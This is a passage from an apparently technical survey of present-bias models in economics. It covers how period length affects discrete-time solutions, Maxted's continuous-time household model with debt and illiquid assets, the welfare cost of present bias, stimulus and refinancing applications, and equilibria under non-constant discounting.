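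They solved the same problem with periods of one year, half a year and one twenty-fifth of a year (about two weeks), and in continuous time. Changing the length of a period requires changing the other parameters to match. If y, σ, R and δ are annual values and Δ is the length of a period in years, the values per period are

$$y_\Delta=\Delta y,\qquad \sigma_\Delta=\sqrt\Delta\,\sigma,\qquad R_\Delta=R^\Delta,\qquad \delta_\Delta=\delta^\Delta,$$

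$$\beta_\Delta=\beta,\qquad u_\Delta(c)=\Delta\,u(c/\Delta).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shocks in units of income, not the volatility of returns. It scales with the square root of Δ because the variances of independent shocks add, so if a year has 25 periods, each must contribute one twenty-fifth of the annual variance. Utility depends on the annual rate of consumption, c/Δ, and accrues over a period of length Δ. Bankruptcy utility also scales with Δ. The present bias β stays the same because Δ changes only when the present ends.

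In the main calibration, average income is 1, σ is one third, the interest rate is zero, δ is 0.95 and utility is logarithmic. Bankruptcy is as bad as living on a tenth of average income forever. Laibson and Maxted set β to 0.5, close to an earlier estimate from life-cycle consumption, although that estimate assumed people are naive.

In the yearly model, a one-penny windfall can cut annual consumption by about 40%. The half-yearly model also has sudden drops in consumption, at different levels of wealth. The two-week model has no such drops over the range of wealth studied, and its consumption function is almost identical to the continuous-time one.

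Laibson and Maxted averaged the squared gap between the discrete-time and continuous-time consumption rates across wealth levels from the bankruptcy threshold to 20 years' income. The table shows the square root of that average as a percentage of annual income. Each row changes one feature of the main calibration.

| Calibration | One year | One tenth of a year | About two weeks | About one week |
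|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (β = 0.5, ρ = 1) | 56 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| No present bias (β = 1) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger bias (β = 0.3) | 159 | 197 | 90 | 20 |
| Lower risk aversion (ρ = 0.75) | 111 | 129 | 55 | 10 |
| Higher risk aversion (ρ = 2) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shocks half as large | 81 | 80 | 48 | 4 |
| Shocks twice as large | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniformly distributed shocks | 71 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
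| Bankruptcy as good as average income | 189 | 76 | 24 | 17 |

Without present bias, even yearly periods give a fair approximation, which may be why economists paid little attention to period length. With present bias, Laibson and Maxted recommend periods of at most about two weeks. They call the range from zero to two weeks the "sweet spot", because any period length within it gives nearly the same predictions.

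But two weeks is too long for some calibrations in the table. With smaller shocks or lower risk aversion, the typical gap at two weeks is still about half of annual income. Laibson and Maxted say the boundary depends on the calibration, and put it at roughly a month for β = 0.5 and a week for β = 0.3. Even at one week, the gap for β = 0.3 is 20% of income, though most estimates of β are well above 0.3. Shortening the period can also widen the gap before narrowing it. With β = 0.3, the gap grows from 159% of income with yearly periods to 279% with periods of one fifth of a year.

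These results still support using the limit to describe people. If the present lasts a day or less, the relevant error is the one for daily periods. Laibson and Maxted did not calculate it, but the larger gaps were still shrinking steeply as the period was shortened from two weeks to one. The two-week figure matters more to researchers who want to work in discrete time and need to know how long their periods can be.

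### Why shorter periods remove the erratic behaviour

A self can push its successor just past a wealth level at which consumption drops only if it controls the successor's wealth fairly precisely. Shocks may move wealth back below that level, or past it without extra saving.

In a period of length Δ, changing the annual rate of consumption by k changes the next self's wealth by kΔ. The standard deviation of the shock is σ√Δ. The ratio of control to noise is therefore

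$$\frac{k\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt\Delta}=\frac{k}{\sigma}\sqrt\Delta,$$

which goes to zero as the period shrinks. Take σ = 1/3 and a self that cuts its consumption rate by half of annual income. In a yearly model, the cut moves the next self's wealth by 1.5 standard deviations. If the next self would otherwise have had an even chance of being above the critical point, the chance rises to 93%. In a two-week model, the same cut moves wealth by 0.3 standard deviations and raises the chance to only 62%. When manipulation works less well, the current self has less reason to make its own consumption jump, which leaves earlier selves with less to exploit.

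The formula also explains some of the differences in the table. Halving the size of the shocks doubles each self's control, and the period would have to be a quarter as long to restore the original ratio. Uniformly distributed shocks have a maximum size, so a self can rule out some outcomes entirely. Higher risk aversion instead makes people less willing to accept the uneven consumption that manipulation requires.

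Economists already knew that enough noise removes the jumps, but a researcher who has matched a model to data cannot simply add more. Laibson and Maxted argue that long periods hide noise that is already there. In the main calibration, the standard deviation of shocks over a year is one third of a year's income, but over a week it is 2.4 times a week's income. A yearly model combines 52 weekly shocks into one, so gains and losses largely cancel before anyone makes a decision.

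As a check, they shortened the periods while keeping the ratio of noise to income constant, so the standard deviation of the shocks fell in proportion to Δ instead of √Δ. Consumption remained erratic even with short periods.

Without noise, the sawtooth equilibria described earlier exist at every period length. The version that Laibson and Maxted construct requires β to be below one half when periods are very short. They also note that solving the same cake-eating problem backwards from a distant last period leads only to the smooth rule. A researcher who uses this method could therefore miss the other equilibria.

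Noise can also be too small relative to wealth. The shocks in this model have a fixed size, so they matter less to a rich household, whose future consumption is easier to predict. Laibson and Maxted expect consumption to become erratic at high enough wealth for any positive period length, so they stop measuring at wealth of 20 years' income. Shorter periods raise the level of wealth at which consumption becomes erratic, and shocks to returns, which grow with wealth, should also help.

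This problem becomes serious when households accumulate wealth. With an annual interest rate of 7%, so that δR exceeds 1, the discrete-time calculations did not converge to a single consumption function. Irregularities at high wealth spread to lower wealth levels with each step of the backward induction. The functions approximately converged near zero wealth, over a range that widened as the periods became shorter.

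### Why a yearly period is inaccurate even for naive people

The yearly model has other sources of error besides erratic behaviour. Full naivety removes the jumps, but a completely naive agent's typical gap with yearly periods is still 58% of income, slightly more than the sophisticated agent's. With two-week periods, the gap is 2%.

This is partly because a person in discrete time cannot consume more than their cash on hand within one period. With yearly periods, someone holding half a year's income can consume at a rate of at most 0.5 times their annual income. With periods of one fiftieth of a year, the same person can consume at up to 25 times their annual income for about a week. Present-biased people with little wealth want to spend it fast, which yearly periods prevent.

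### Choosing how to calculate the solution

A model with shorter periods takes longer to solve. Laibson and Maxted judge two-week periods feasible in a typical life-cycle model, but not five-minute ones. Shorter periods also require a finer grid of wealth levels. If savings can change only in fixed steps, one step changes the annual rate of consumption about fifty times as much with weekly periods as with yearly ones.

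Continuous time avoids this trade-off, but the present-biased person's equation violates a condition that guarantees the usual numerical method will converge. One can solve for the substitute consumer introduced in the uniqueness proof, whose equation satisfies the condition, and divide that consumer's consumption by ψ. Laibson and Maxted show that this also works approximately in discrete time if the periods are short. With two-week periods, β = 0.5 and logarithmic utility, twice the substitute's consumption is close to the present-biased person's.

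### Where the present is too long

The evidence for a short present concerns individual psychology. Laibson and Maxted caution that short periods may not suit other kinds of time-inconsistency, such as a government's. A government may give extra weight to spending while it is in office, in which case its "present" lasts for years.

Suppose a government loses office at random after an average of four years, so that λ = 0.25, and the other parameters are those in Harris and Laibson's table. With logarithmic utility, it consumes 6.9% of wealth a year, compared with 7.5% in the limit. With ρ = ½, the figures are 9.8% and 14.2%, so the limit overstates spending by almost half. The generations in Phelps and Pollak's original model are even further from the limit. If election dates are fixed, the best policy also depends on the time left, as described earlier for a present of fixed length. The approximation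 can also fail for a one-off reward, because the size of the reward does not shrink with the length of the present.

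## Adding risky income, debt, illiquid assets and naivety

The saving problem so far has one asset, constant labour income and a person who foresees their own bias. Real households have fluctuating wages, credit cards, and retirement accounts that are costly to draw on. Maxted adds these to the instantaneous-gratification model. If no hard borrowing limit ever binds, a present-biased household consumes a fixed multiple of what an otherwise identical household without the bias would.

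### A household with two kinds of wealth

The household holds liquid wealth b, such as a bank balance, and illiquid wealth a, such as a retirement account. A negative b is debt. Income y jumps randomly between a few levels, moving from y to y′ at rate q(y, y′). The average interest rate r(b) is higher on debt than on savings and can rise with the amount owed. The illiquid asset has expected return r_a and volatility σ. The household moves wealth into it at rate d, which is negative for withdrawals, and pays a transaction cost χ(d, a).

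The equation for the continuation value v gains a term for each new feature:

$$\begin{aligned}\gamma v={}&u(c)+\big(y+r(b)b-d-\chi(d,a)-c\big)\,v_b+(r_a a+d)\,v_a\\&+\tfrac12\sigma^2a^2v_{aa}+\sum_{y'}q(y,y')\big[v(b,a,y')-v(b,a,y)\big],\end{aligned}$$

where subscripts on v denote slopes. The household makes two choices, consumption and deposits:

$$u'(c)=\beta v_b,\qquad 1+\chi_d=\frac{v_a}{v_b}.$$

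β cancels out of the condition for deposits. Moving wealth between accounts affects only later selves, so the current self multiplies the value of both kinds of wealth by β.

### Comparing the household with an unbiased one

The substitute consumer from the uniqueness proof solves this problem too. Maxted assumes that a household that starts above the borrowing limit never reaches it. The substitute's separate utility function at the limit then plays no role, and for ρ ≠ 1 its main utility function û simplifies to

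$$\hat u(\hat c)=\frac{\xi\,\hat c^{\,1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho},\qquad \xi=\frac{\psi^{\rho}}{\beta},\qquad \psi=\frac{\rho-(1-\beta)}{\rho}.$$

This is the original utility function u multiplied by ξ, plus a constant. With logarithmic utility, û is u minus a constant. Neither change affects choices, so the substitute behaves exactly like an exponential household, meaning one with the same u and γ but β = 1. If č is that household's consumption, the sophisticated present-biased household consumes

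$$c=\frac{\check c}{\psi}=\frac{\rho}{\rho-(1-\beta)}\,\check c.$$

For β = 0.75 and ρ = 2, the multiple is 2/1.75 = 1.143. The multiple is the same for people without labour income, whose consumption has a simple formula. With risky wages and several assets, č usually has no formula, but the ratio between the two households' consumption is still exact.

The comparison is between a present-biased household and an exponential one with the same wealth and income. Over time the present-biased household comes to have less wealth, and it may end up consuming less.

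The assumption about borrowing limits is weaker than it may seem, because it places no ceiling on interest rates. A household that has used up its credit card can go to a payday lender, a pawnshop or a loan shark. Maxted argues that very high but finite borrowing costs are more realistic than a limit beyond which nobody will lend at any interest rate.

### Naive households

A naive household expects its later selves to have a present-bias parameter βE, which is higher than the true β and at most 1. It believes those selves will be sophisticated and follow the equilibrium for βE. Let vE be the continuation value that this equilibrium would produce. The current self values wealth using vE but applies its true β, so it sets u′(c) = βvE_b.

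The imagined later selves have a substitute consumer of their own, with ψE = (ρ−(1−βE))/ρ in place of ψ. This substitute also consumes č, so vE_b is (ψE^ρ/βE)č^(−ρ). Putting this into the household's condition gives

$$c=\left(\frac{\beta_E}{\beta}\right)^{1/\rho}\frac{\rho}{\rho-(1-\beta_E)}\;\check c.$$

A fully naive household has βE = 1, and its multiple reduces to β^(−1/ρ). With β = 0.75, the multiples are as follows.

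| Relative risk aversion ρ | Sophisticated | Fully naive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 1.778 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1.143 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 1.053 | 1.059 |

As in the three-period cake problem, naive and sophisticated households consume the same amount when ρ = 1, and naive households consume more when ρ > 1. In discrete time this ranking can fail if wages are risky, but with an instantaneous present it holds as long as no borrowing limit binds.

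### What spending data can reveal

A sophisticated household with β = 0.75 and a fully naive one with β = 0.766 both consume 1.143 times č when ρ = 2. They also follow the same rule for deposits. Starting from the same position, they would have identical spending and account balances for ever. More generally, a sophisticated household with bias β behaves like a naive one whose true bias is

$$\beta'=\beta_E\left[\frac{\rho-(1-\beta)}{\rho-(1-\beta_E)}\right]^{\rho}.$$

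To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence about how people expect themselves to behave. Maxted suggests looking at procrastination, the contracts people sign and how accurately they budget. Another option is an experiment like the one in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which estimated both characteristics together by having people do real tasks.

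Risky wages make it easier to distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience. A sophisticated household's effective discount rate is still γ + (1−β)c_b, where c_b is the slope of consumption with respect to liquid wealth. With risky wages, c_b is usually larger when the household has little liquid wealth, so the household is impatient when it is poor and becomes more patient as it builds up savings. An exponential household has the same discount rate at every level of wealth.

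### Solving a model in practice

These results give researchers a short procedure for adding present bias to an existing model:

1. Solve the exponential household's problem numerically, with the same γ.
2. Multiply its consumption by the factor for the chosen β and βE, and leave its rule for deposits unchanged.
3. Recalculate how wealth evolves, because the present-biased household saves less.
4. Check that the household never reaches the borrowing limit.

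One numerical solution is enough for a population whose members differ in β and βE but share the same γ and ρ.

Solving the present-biased household's equation directly is less reliable, as noted earlier. The usual method calculates v at evenly spaced levels of wealth. Its convergence proof requires that raising v at one point never lowers the value the equation implies at a neighbouring point. With one asset and a constant income, this condition fails when

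$$\psi c<y+rb<c.$$

In this range the present-biased household runs down its wealth while the substitute, who consumes ψc, saves.

The procedure extends to transaction costs that do not depend on the amount moved and, with a small change, to housing that people enjoy living in. If utility depends on c^η times a power of housing, 1 − η(1−ρ) replaces ρ in the formula for the multiple. With η = 0.7, ρ = 2 and β = 0.75, this raises a sophisticated household's multiple from 1.143 to 1.172.

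### Borrowing at any interest rate

Suppose income is constant at 1, savings earn 3%, γ is 5% and credit-card debt costs more than 5%. An exponential household runs its wealth down to zero and then lives on its income. A sophisticated household with β = 0.75 and ρ = 2 consumes 1.143 times as much, so it starts to borrow when its wealth reaches zero. Maxted proves that it borrows however high the card's interest rate is.

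The household may borrow little. As debt grows, an exponential household would cut its spending to repay, and the present-biased household's spending falls in proportion. When the card charges 15%, debt settles at about 23% of annual income, and the household pays 3.4% of its income in interest. At 30%, debt settles at 8.5% of annual income and interest is 2.6% of income. At 10,000%, debt would be about 0.02% of annual income, but interest would still be 2% of income.

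This explains why a penalty rate is no use as a commitment device. A higher rate discourages borrowing but makes the remaining debt more expensive. For a household that is not yet in debt, the two effects cancel exactly, because its continuation value v is a rescaled version of the exponential household's, which does not depend on the card's rate since that household never borrows. A household already in debt is worse off with the higher rate. A ban on borrowing would help, because a household with no wealth would then consume exactly 1 forever. Being able to borrow, at any of these rates, is as bad for that household as permanently losing 2% of its consumption.

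In a 2022 discussion of Maxted's paper, the economist Taha Choukhmane pointed out that the result on borrowing does not carry over to a simple discrete-time model, because one period's interest can outweigh the bias. Ignoring ordinary discounting, someone with β = 0.75 and no wealth will not borrow if one period's interest exceeds a third of the loan. This threshold is 33% a year when periods last a year, but about 12,000% a year when they last a day. The continuous-time prediction therefore holds at any ordinary interest rate when the present lasts a day or less.

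### Why illiquid assets do not provide commitment

In Maxted's model, a present-biased household follows the same rule for deposits and withdrawals as an exponential one, whatever its β or βE. Present bias therefore creates no demand for locking money away to protect it from later selves, although economists since Strotz have expected such demand from sophisticated people.

The illiquid account fails as a commitment device because the household can always pay for today's spending from its bank balance or by borrowing. It therefore overspends by the same factor however hard it is to withdraw from the account. Maxted compares designing commitment devices to Whack-a-Mole, since blocking one source of funds leaves others open.

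The result is only that β does not separately affect how people use illiquid accounts. The accounts could still affect how much people save. In support of the result, Maxted cites a study in which people withdrew 30–40% of their retirement account deposits before retirement. But most of the money stayed in, and the figure does not measure how much people would have saved without the accounts.

Laibson's 1997 model led to the opposite conclusion because its consumers were always at a hard limit on their liquid funds. By putting money into the illiquid asset, they ensured that their later selves would hit that limit too, and the limit provided the commitment.

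### The cost of present bias

To measure the welfare cost of present bias, Maxted imagines a perfect commitment device that makes all later selves behave as if β were 1, in return for a permanent tax τ on consumption. This cost is the τ at which the household is equally well off with or without the device.

A household that spends č under the tax gets utility u((1−τ)č). Under constant relative risk aversion, this is again u multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so the tax does not change how much the household spends. The present-biased household's value equals that of a substitute who also spends č but has utility û. The two values are therefore equal when

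$$(1-\tau)^{1-\rho}=\xi.$$

For a naive household, ξ has to reflect what it actually does and not what it expects to do. If α = č/c is the inverse of the consumption multiple, the general formula is

$$\xi=\frac{\alpha^{\rho}}{1-\rho+\rho\alpha},\qquad \tau=1-\xi^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

With β = 0.75, ρ = 2 and full awareness, α is 0.875 and ξ is 0.766/0.75 = 1.021, which gives a tax of 2.0%. With logarithmic utility, the formula becomes τ = 1 − e^((β−1)/β)/β for both sophisticated and naive households.

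| ρ | β = 0.75, sophisticated | β = 0.75, naive | β = 0.5, sophisticated | β = 0.5, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.1% | 8.4% |

Maxted highlights the 17.2% figure because one study of spending over the life cycle estimated β at 0.5 with full naivety. The table shows a far smaller cost at β = 0.75, which Maxted regards as a conservative choice for saving models. For a fully naive household with ρ = 2 and β of 0.25 or less, the cost is not finite. The household spends so fast that its realised value is minus infinity, although at every moment it expects to stop overspending immediately.

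The welfare loss from present bias does not depend on wealth, income risk, interest rates or transaction costs. A change in any of these therefore makes a present-biased household better off only if it would also benefit an exponential one. No exponential household would choose to pay a higher borrowing rate or a withdrawal penalty. Present bias can greatly reduce welfare, yet people cannot reduce the loss by imposing financial penalties on themselves, a result Maxted calls the "present-bias dilemma".

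Education can help if ρ is above 1. With β = 0.5 and ρ = 2, making a fully naive household sophisticated lowers the cost from 17.2% to 11.1%.

A government can also return the revenue from a penalty to the people who pay it. In Maxted's example, every household has logarithmic utility, β = 0.75, an income of 1 and savings of 3, and both the interest rate and γ are 3%. A consumption tax of 2.68% pays for a subsidy that raises the return on savings to 4%, and households then consume the ideal amount, 1.09. Without present bias, they would spend less and pay less tax, so the same policy would raise only three quarters of the money needed for the subsidy.

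### Whether v is the right measure of welfare

These costs measure welfare only by the continuation value v. In discrete time, one could object that this ignores the extra weight each self gives to its own present. Maxted mentions an argument by the economists Bernheim and Rangel that the current self may be a better judge of its immediate experience than a distant self.

All selves rank complete future paths by v when the present is instantaneous, and they nearly do when it is short. Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2024), in *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy*, calculate that with β = 0.83 and constant consumption, the current week accounts for 0.02% of a self's total value. A self would gain far more if its successors stopped overspending than it would lose by not overspending in its own week.

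A related objection is that judging welfare by the preferences of the self at the starting date, as economists often do, is arbitrary. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, reply that in a consumption-saving problem, all selves prefer the starting self's plan to the path the person actually follows, however much later selves care about past consumption. When the present lasts only an instant, the starting self's plan maximises v at every later date, so their result also supports using v.

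Agreement among the selves is a weaker basis for judging naive households. A fully naive household believes its later selves have no bias, so it would see no reason to pay for commitment. An outside observer can calculate the 17.2% loss from what the household will actually do, but the household does not foresee it.

### What changes when a borrowing limit binds

Many of these conclusions fail if the household can reach a hard borrowing limit. The equilibrium is still unique, and one can still use the substitute consumer to find it. But the substitute now gets a bonus at the limit and no longer behaves like an exponential household, so the fixed multiple no longer holds. Illiquid assets become useful again, because the current self can put wealth into them so that later selves are left at the limit.

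Maxted illustrates this with a model economy in which households can borrow up to a third of average income. He compares a version without present bias (β = 1, γ = 3.5%) to one with it (β = 0.75, γ = 2.5%). Both produce an interest rate of 3% and the same average wealth. With present bias, about 12% of households are at the borrowing limit, compared with 3% without it, and low-income households spend 24.6% of a small windfall within a quarter, compared with 4.5%. Present-biased households save more once they are rich, because their long-run discount rate γ is lower, and the richest 1% hold over 40% more wealth than in the economy without present bias.

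Sophisticated households spend more than naive ones near the limit, whereas without a limit they would spend less, because ρ is 2 in this economy. They know that their later selves will soon spend anything they save, so they see little point in saving. Naive households don't anticipate this. The claim that spending data cannot reveal naivety therefore does not apply to people close to a hard limit.

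Choukhmane compares Maxted's results to the Modigliani-Miller theorem, under which a firm's value does not depend on how it finances itself. The theorem is useful partly because it shows which assumptions must fail for financing to matter. Choukhmane argues that β can affect the demand for illiquid assets only if at least one of three assumptions fails: borrowing limits never bind, households' borrowing terms are set outside the model, and the equilibrium is Markov-perfect. The Markov assumption fails, for example, if people keep personal rules such as never touching their savings. Such rules can act like hard limits even when lenders impose none.

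Choukhmane also suggests Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model as an alternative. It is easy to solve in discrete time, can allow for naivety and fits Choukhmane's intuitions about commitment better.

### An application to fiscal and monetary policy

Maxted and colleagues use an instantaneous present to study how American homeowners respond to stimulus payments and interest-rate cuts. The households in their model have risky income, a bank account, a credit card with a hard limit, and a house with a fixed-rate mortgage.

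The households are fully naive, which keeps the model simple despite the hard limit. Each expects its later selves to behave like an exponential household, so its v is the exponential household's value function even where the limit binds. It consumes β^(−1/ρ) times č unless it is at the limit and cannot afford that much, in which case it consumes everything available to it.

With ρ = 2, the model needs β = 0.83 and γ = 0.88% to match average credit-card debt of 9% of income and the typical size of mortgages. An exponential version with γ = 1.25% matches the mortgages but produces card debt of only 3% of income.

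| | Exponential | Present-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households at the credit limit | 0.1% | 12.0% |
| Share of a $1,000 payment consumed within a quarter | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| Same, for low-income households | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| Share of a $1,000 payment spent within a quarter, including on durable goods | 12.7% | 30.2% |

Households consume an estimated 15–25% of stimulus payments within a quarter, so the present-biased model's prediction is much closer. Maxted and colleagues did not choose β to match this figure, so the comparison is a real test of the model. But the model does not explain why some households with plenty of liquid savings also spend a large share of such payments. Models of temptation can also produce the high average.

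Interest-rate cuts work mainly through refinancing. When the interest rate falls from 1% to 0%, about 70% of households would benefit from refinancing their mortgage, and three quarters of those who do so borrow extra against their home. β does not affect the size of the new mortgage, for the same reason that it does not affect deposits into an illiquid account. But present-biased households spend the extra cash faster.

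They are also slow to refinance, because the paperwork takes effort. A naive household discounts tomorrow's effort by β and expects to do the task then, so it keeps postponing even a very small task. Any degree of naivety is enough to cause this delay, whereas fully sophisticated households would not put off such a small task. In the model, households refinance only during brief windows when the effort is unusually low, such as a free weekend. Maxted and colleagues set the frequency of these windows so that half of the households that should refinance do so within a year.

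Because of the delay, the rate cut initially raises consumption slightly less than in the exponential version, by 3.6% rather than 3.7%. The exponential response then fades, while the present-biased one lasts for all three years the model covers. If households stopped procrastinating for one quarter after the cut, the initial effect would roughly double and then fade quickly. These figures leave out the effects of higher spending on wages, prices and employment, because the model includes only households.

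## Deterministic problems with other discount functions

The instantaneous-gratification model is simple because its discount function has a single drop at the start. If impatience instead fades over months or years, the value of a future path depends on when each part of it arrives, and one value function is no longer enough. The selves still play the same kind of game, but its equilibrium satisfies a version of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with an extra term. This term is hard to calculate, and with it the argument that guaranteed a unique equilibrium no longer works.

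Suppose that returns are certain, so that wealth changes by

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)-c.$$

For a saver with a constant return, f(x) = μx + y. For a fish stock or a country's capital, f rises less steeply as x grows. The discount function D(t) starts at 1, and the discount rate at delay t, γ(t) = −D′(t)/D(t), falls from γ(0) toward the long-run rate γ.

### Equilibrium when each self controls an instant

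If every self follows the rule c(x), the self in control values the resulting path at

$$w(x)=\int_0^\infty D(t)\,u(c(x_t))\,dt,\qquad x_0=x.$$

A self that controls a single instant cannot change this value. Ekeland and Lazrak therefore let the self commit its immediate successors for a short time ε. They compare this with perfect competition, where one trader is too small to move prices but a small group of traders can move them slightly.

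Suppose the self consumes at the rate a, instead of c(x), until ε has passed. Its utility during that time changes by [u(a) − u(c(x))]ε, and the wealth it passes on changes by [c(x) − a]ε. Later selves return to the rule, so each unit of that wealth is worth w′(x). The total gain is

$$\varepsilon\,\Big\{u(a)-u(c(x))+w'(x)\,[c(x)-a]\Big\}$$

plus terms that shrink faster than ε. The rule is an equilibrium if the expression in braces is never positive, whatever the values of a and x. Because u is concave, this is equivalent to

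$$u'(c(x))=w'(x).$$

A time-consistent consumer satisfies the same condition, but with a different w′(x). Here w′(x) measures the value of an extra unit of wealth when later selves spend it as they please.

### An equation with one extra term

To find w, Karp (2007), in *Non-constant discounting in continuous time*, divides time into stages of length ε and then lets ε shrink. Let c₀ be consumption in the current stage and cᵢ consumption i stages later. The current self and its successor have the values

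$$w(x)=\varepsilon\,[u(c_0)+D(\varepsilon)u(c_1)+D(2\varepsilon)u(c_2)+\cdots],$$

$$w(x_\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\,[u(c_1)+D(\varepsilon)u(c_2)+\cdots].$$

Under exponential discounting, the current self's value would be εu(c₀) plus the successor's value times e^(−γε). For any other discount function there is a remainder:

$$w(x)=\varepsilon u(c_0)+e^{-\gamma\varepsilon}w(x_\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\sum_{i\ge1}\Big[e^{-\gamma\varepsilon}D((i-1)\varepsilon)-D(i\varepsilon)\Big]u(c_i).$$

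The square bracket shows how much less weight the current self gives to utility at stage i than it would if it took its successor's weight and discounted it at γ for one more stage. When ε is small, the bracket is close to D(t)[γ(t) − γ]ε, and the sum approaches the integral

$$K(x)=\int_0^\infty D(t)\,[\gamma(t)-\gamma]\,u(c(x_t))\,dt.$$

Expanding w(x_ε) around x and dividing by ε gives Karp's dynamic programming equation:

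$$\gamma w(x)+K(x)=\max_c\big\{u(c)+(f(x)-c)\,w'(x)\big\}.$$

The self can treat K as given when it chooses c. Its consumption changes the wealth later selves start with, but the effect through K is proportional to ε², while the terms in braces are proportional to ε.

If the discount rate is constant, K is zero and the equation is the usual one. Otherwise K depends on consumption at every later date, so calculating it requires the equilibrium rule, which in turn depends on w. Ekeland and Lazrak derive an equivalent equation whose left-hand side is w times an effective discount rate. This rate is an average of the rates γ(t), each weighted by the contribution that utility at date t makes to w.

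Karp points out that a time-consistent planner with discount rate γ and utility u(c) − K(x) would have the same equation. If utility is positive and rises with wealth along the path, K acts as a penalty on holding wealth, so the planner saves less. This planner resembles the substitute consumer of the uniqueness proof, but Harris and Laibson can write down the substitute's utility function from u and β before solving anything, whereas K is unknown until one has found an equilibrium. A different equilibrium would have a different K, so even if the planner's problem has only one solution for each K, there could still be more than one K.

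Differentiating the equation with respect to wealth gives a rule for the growth of consumption under constant relative risk aversion:

$$\rho\,\frac{\dot c}{c}=f'(x)-\left[\gamma+\frac{K'(x)}{u'(c)}\right].$$

The term in brackets is the rate at which the person appears to discount. Karp shows that a constant discount rate could produce the same behaviour only if K′(x)/u′(c) is the same at every level of wealth, as it is in the logarithmic case that Barro solved.

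The derivation assumes that w and the consumption rule are smooth. It also yields only necessary conditions, because the standard tests for a maximum do not apply when K is part of the solution. Karp therefore calls the solutions "candidate" equilibria. Little is known about when solutions exist. Ekeland and Lazrak report a theorem that, for problems with a final date, guarantees a solution only close to that date and only for very smooth functions.

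### Replacing the integral with a differential equation

The random present avoids the integral over the future path. Its expected discount function is (1−β)e^(−(γ+λ)t) + βe^(−γt), for which

$$D(t)\,[\gamma(t)-\gamma]=\lambda(1-\beta)\,e^{-(\gamma+\lambda)t}.$$

So K is λ times the value of the utility stream (1−β)u(c), discounted at γ + λ. That value is the difference between w and βv, which gives

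$$K=\lambda(w-\beta v).$$

Substituting this into Karp's equation produces the equation for w in the present-future model. Like any value discounted at a constant rate, K also satisfies a differential equation of its own:

$$(\gamma+\lambda)K=\lambda(1-\beta)\,u(c)+(f(x)-c)\,K'.$$

Karp derives an equation of this form for any mixture of two exponentials. A mixture of three requires two such equations.

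As λ grows, K approaches (1−β)u(c). If utility is a constant one unit a year, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, for example, K is 0.2975 when the present averages a month and 0.3 in the limit. The whole future path has then dropped out, and only current consumption remains. Karp's equation becomes

$$\gamma w+(1-\beta)\,u(c(x))=\max_c\big\{u(c)+(f(x)-c)\,w'\big\}.$$

In equilibrium the two utility terms partly cancel and leave γw = βu(c) + (f(x) − c)w′, which is the equation for v multiplied by β. The self still gives u(c) full weight when maximising, because the K on the left comes from its successors' consumption. The limit also reproduces the extra impatience found earlier, since K′/u′ becomes (1−β)c′(x).

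### A drop at a fixed date

If the weight drops by the factor β after a fixed delay τ, then γ(t) equals γ except at the drop. All of K comes from that one moment:

$$K(x)=(1-\beta)\,e^{-\gamma\tau}\,u(c(x_\tau)).$$

Finding K at one level of wealth now requires knowing consumption at the level the person will have reached after τ. As τ goes to zero, the two levels converge and K again approaches (1−β)u(c). A present of fixed length and one of random length therefore have the same limiting equation.

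Ekeland and Lazrak confirm this for a person who consumes a constant fraction α of wealth, with a constant return and no borrowing limit. In the notation used for the random present, their condition is

$$\alpha=\frac{\tilde\gamma}{\rho-(1-\beta)e^{-k\tau}},\qquad k=\tilde\gamma+(1-\rho)\alpha,\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma-(1-\rho)\mu.$$

Setting τ to zero gives γ̃/(ρ+β−1), the fraction in the instantaneous-gratification model. The two kinds of present give nearly the same fraction well before τ reaches zero. The table shows the percentage of wealth consumed each year when β = 2/3, γ = 5%, μ = 6% and ρ = ½.

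| Length of the present | Fixed | Random, with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10.53 | 10.57 |
| One month | 11.84 | 11.84 |
| An instant | 12.00 | 12.00 |

Ekeland and Lazrak first shrink the time for which a self can commit, while τ is still positive, and then let τ go to zero. Luttmer and Mariotti warned that the drop could disappear if the limits were taken in the opposite order.

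### A staircase of savings in discrete time

With an infinite horizon there may be more than one equilibrium. The best-known example is in discrete time. Krusell and Smith (2002), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, choose any level of wealth x̄ and construct a savings rule that leads there. With a constant gross return R, the construction works if

$$1+\frac{1-\delta}{\beta\delta}<R<\frac{1}{\beta\delta}.$$

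With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, this means an interest rate between 7.5% and 50% per period. If β = 1, the range is empty.

Below x̄, the rule is a step function with infinitely many steps, at s₀ < s₁ < s₂ < …, which approach x̄. A self whose wealth lies between sₙ and sₙ₊₁ leaves its successor sₙ₊₁. Krusell and Smith place the steps so that a self with wealth sₙ is indifferent between leaving sₙ and leaving sₙ₊₁.

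The current self does not want to leave slightly more than sₙ₊₁, because its successor would spend all of the extra. Near x̄, consumption hardly changes from one period to the next, so an extra unit saved is worth only βδR, which is less than 1. Leaving slightly less than sₙ₊₁ would push the successor down a step, making it save less too. The successor barely minds this, because it is almost indifferent. The current self does mind, because it discounts by δ between the next two periods while its successor discounts by βδ, and this disagreement keeps each self on the staircase.

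Since x̄ was arbitrary, wealth could apparently settle anywhere. Different staircases can also lead to the same x̄. However, the theorem describes the rule only on an interval around x̄ and covers only choices within that interval.

### Smooth rules and an interval of steady states

Karp finds a similar indeterminacy in continuous time without any jumps. Suppose wealth settles at x̄, and let s = c′(x̄) be the rate at which the selves would spend an extra unit of wealth there. The extra wealth then shrinks at the rate s − f′(x̄), which has to be positive if x̄ is stable. Spending it raises consumption after t years by s times whatever remains, so the equilibrium condition u′(c) = w′ becomes

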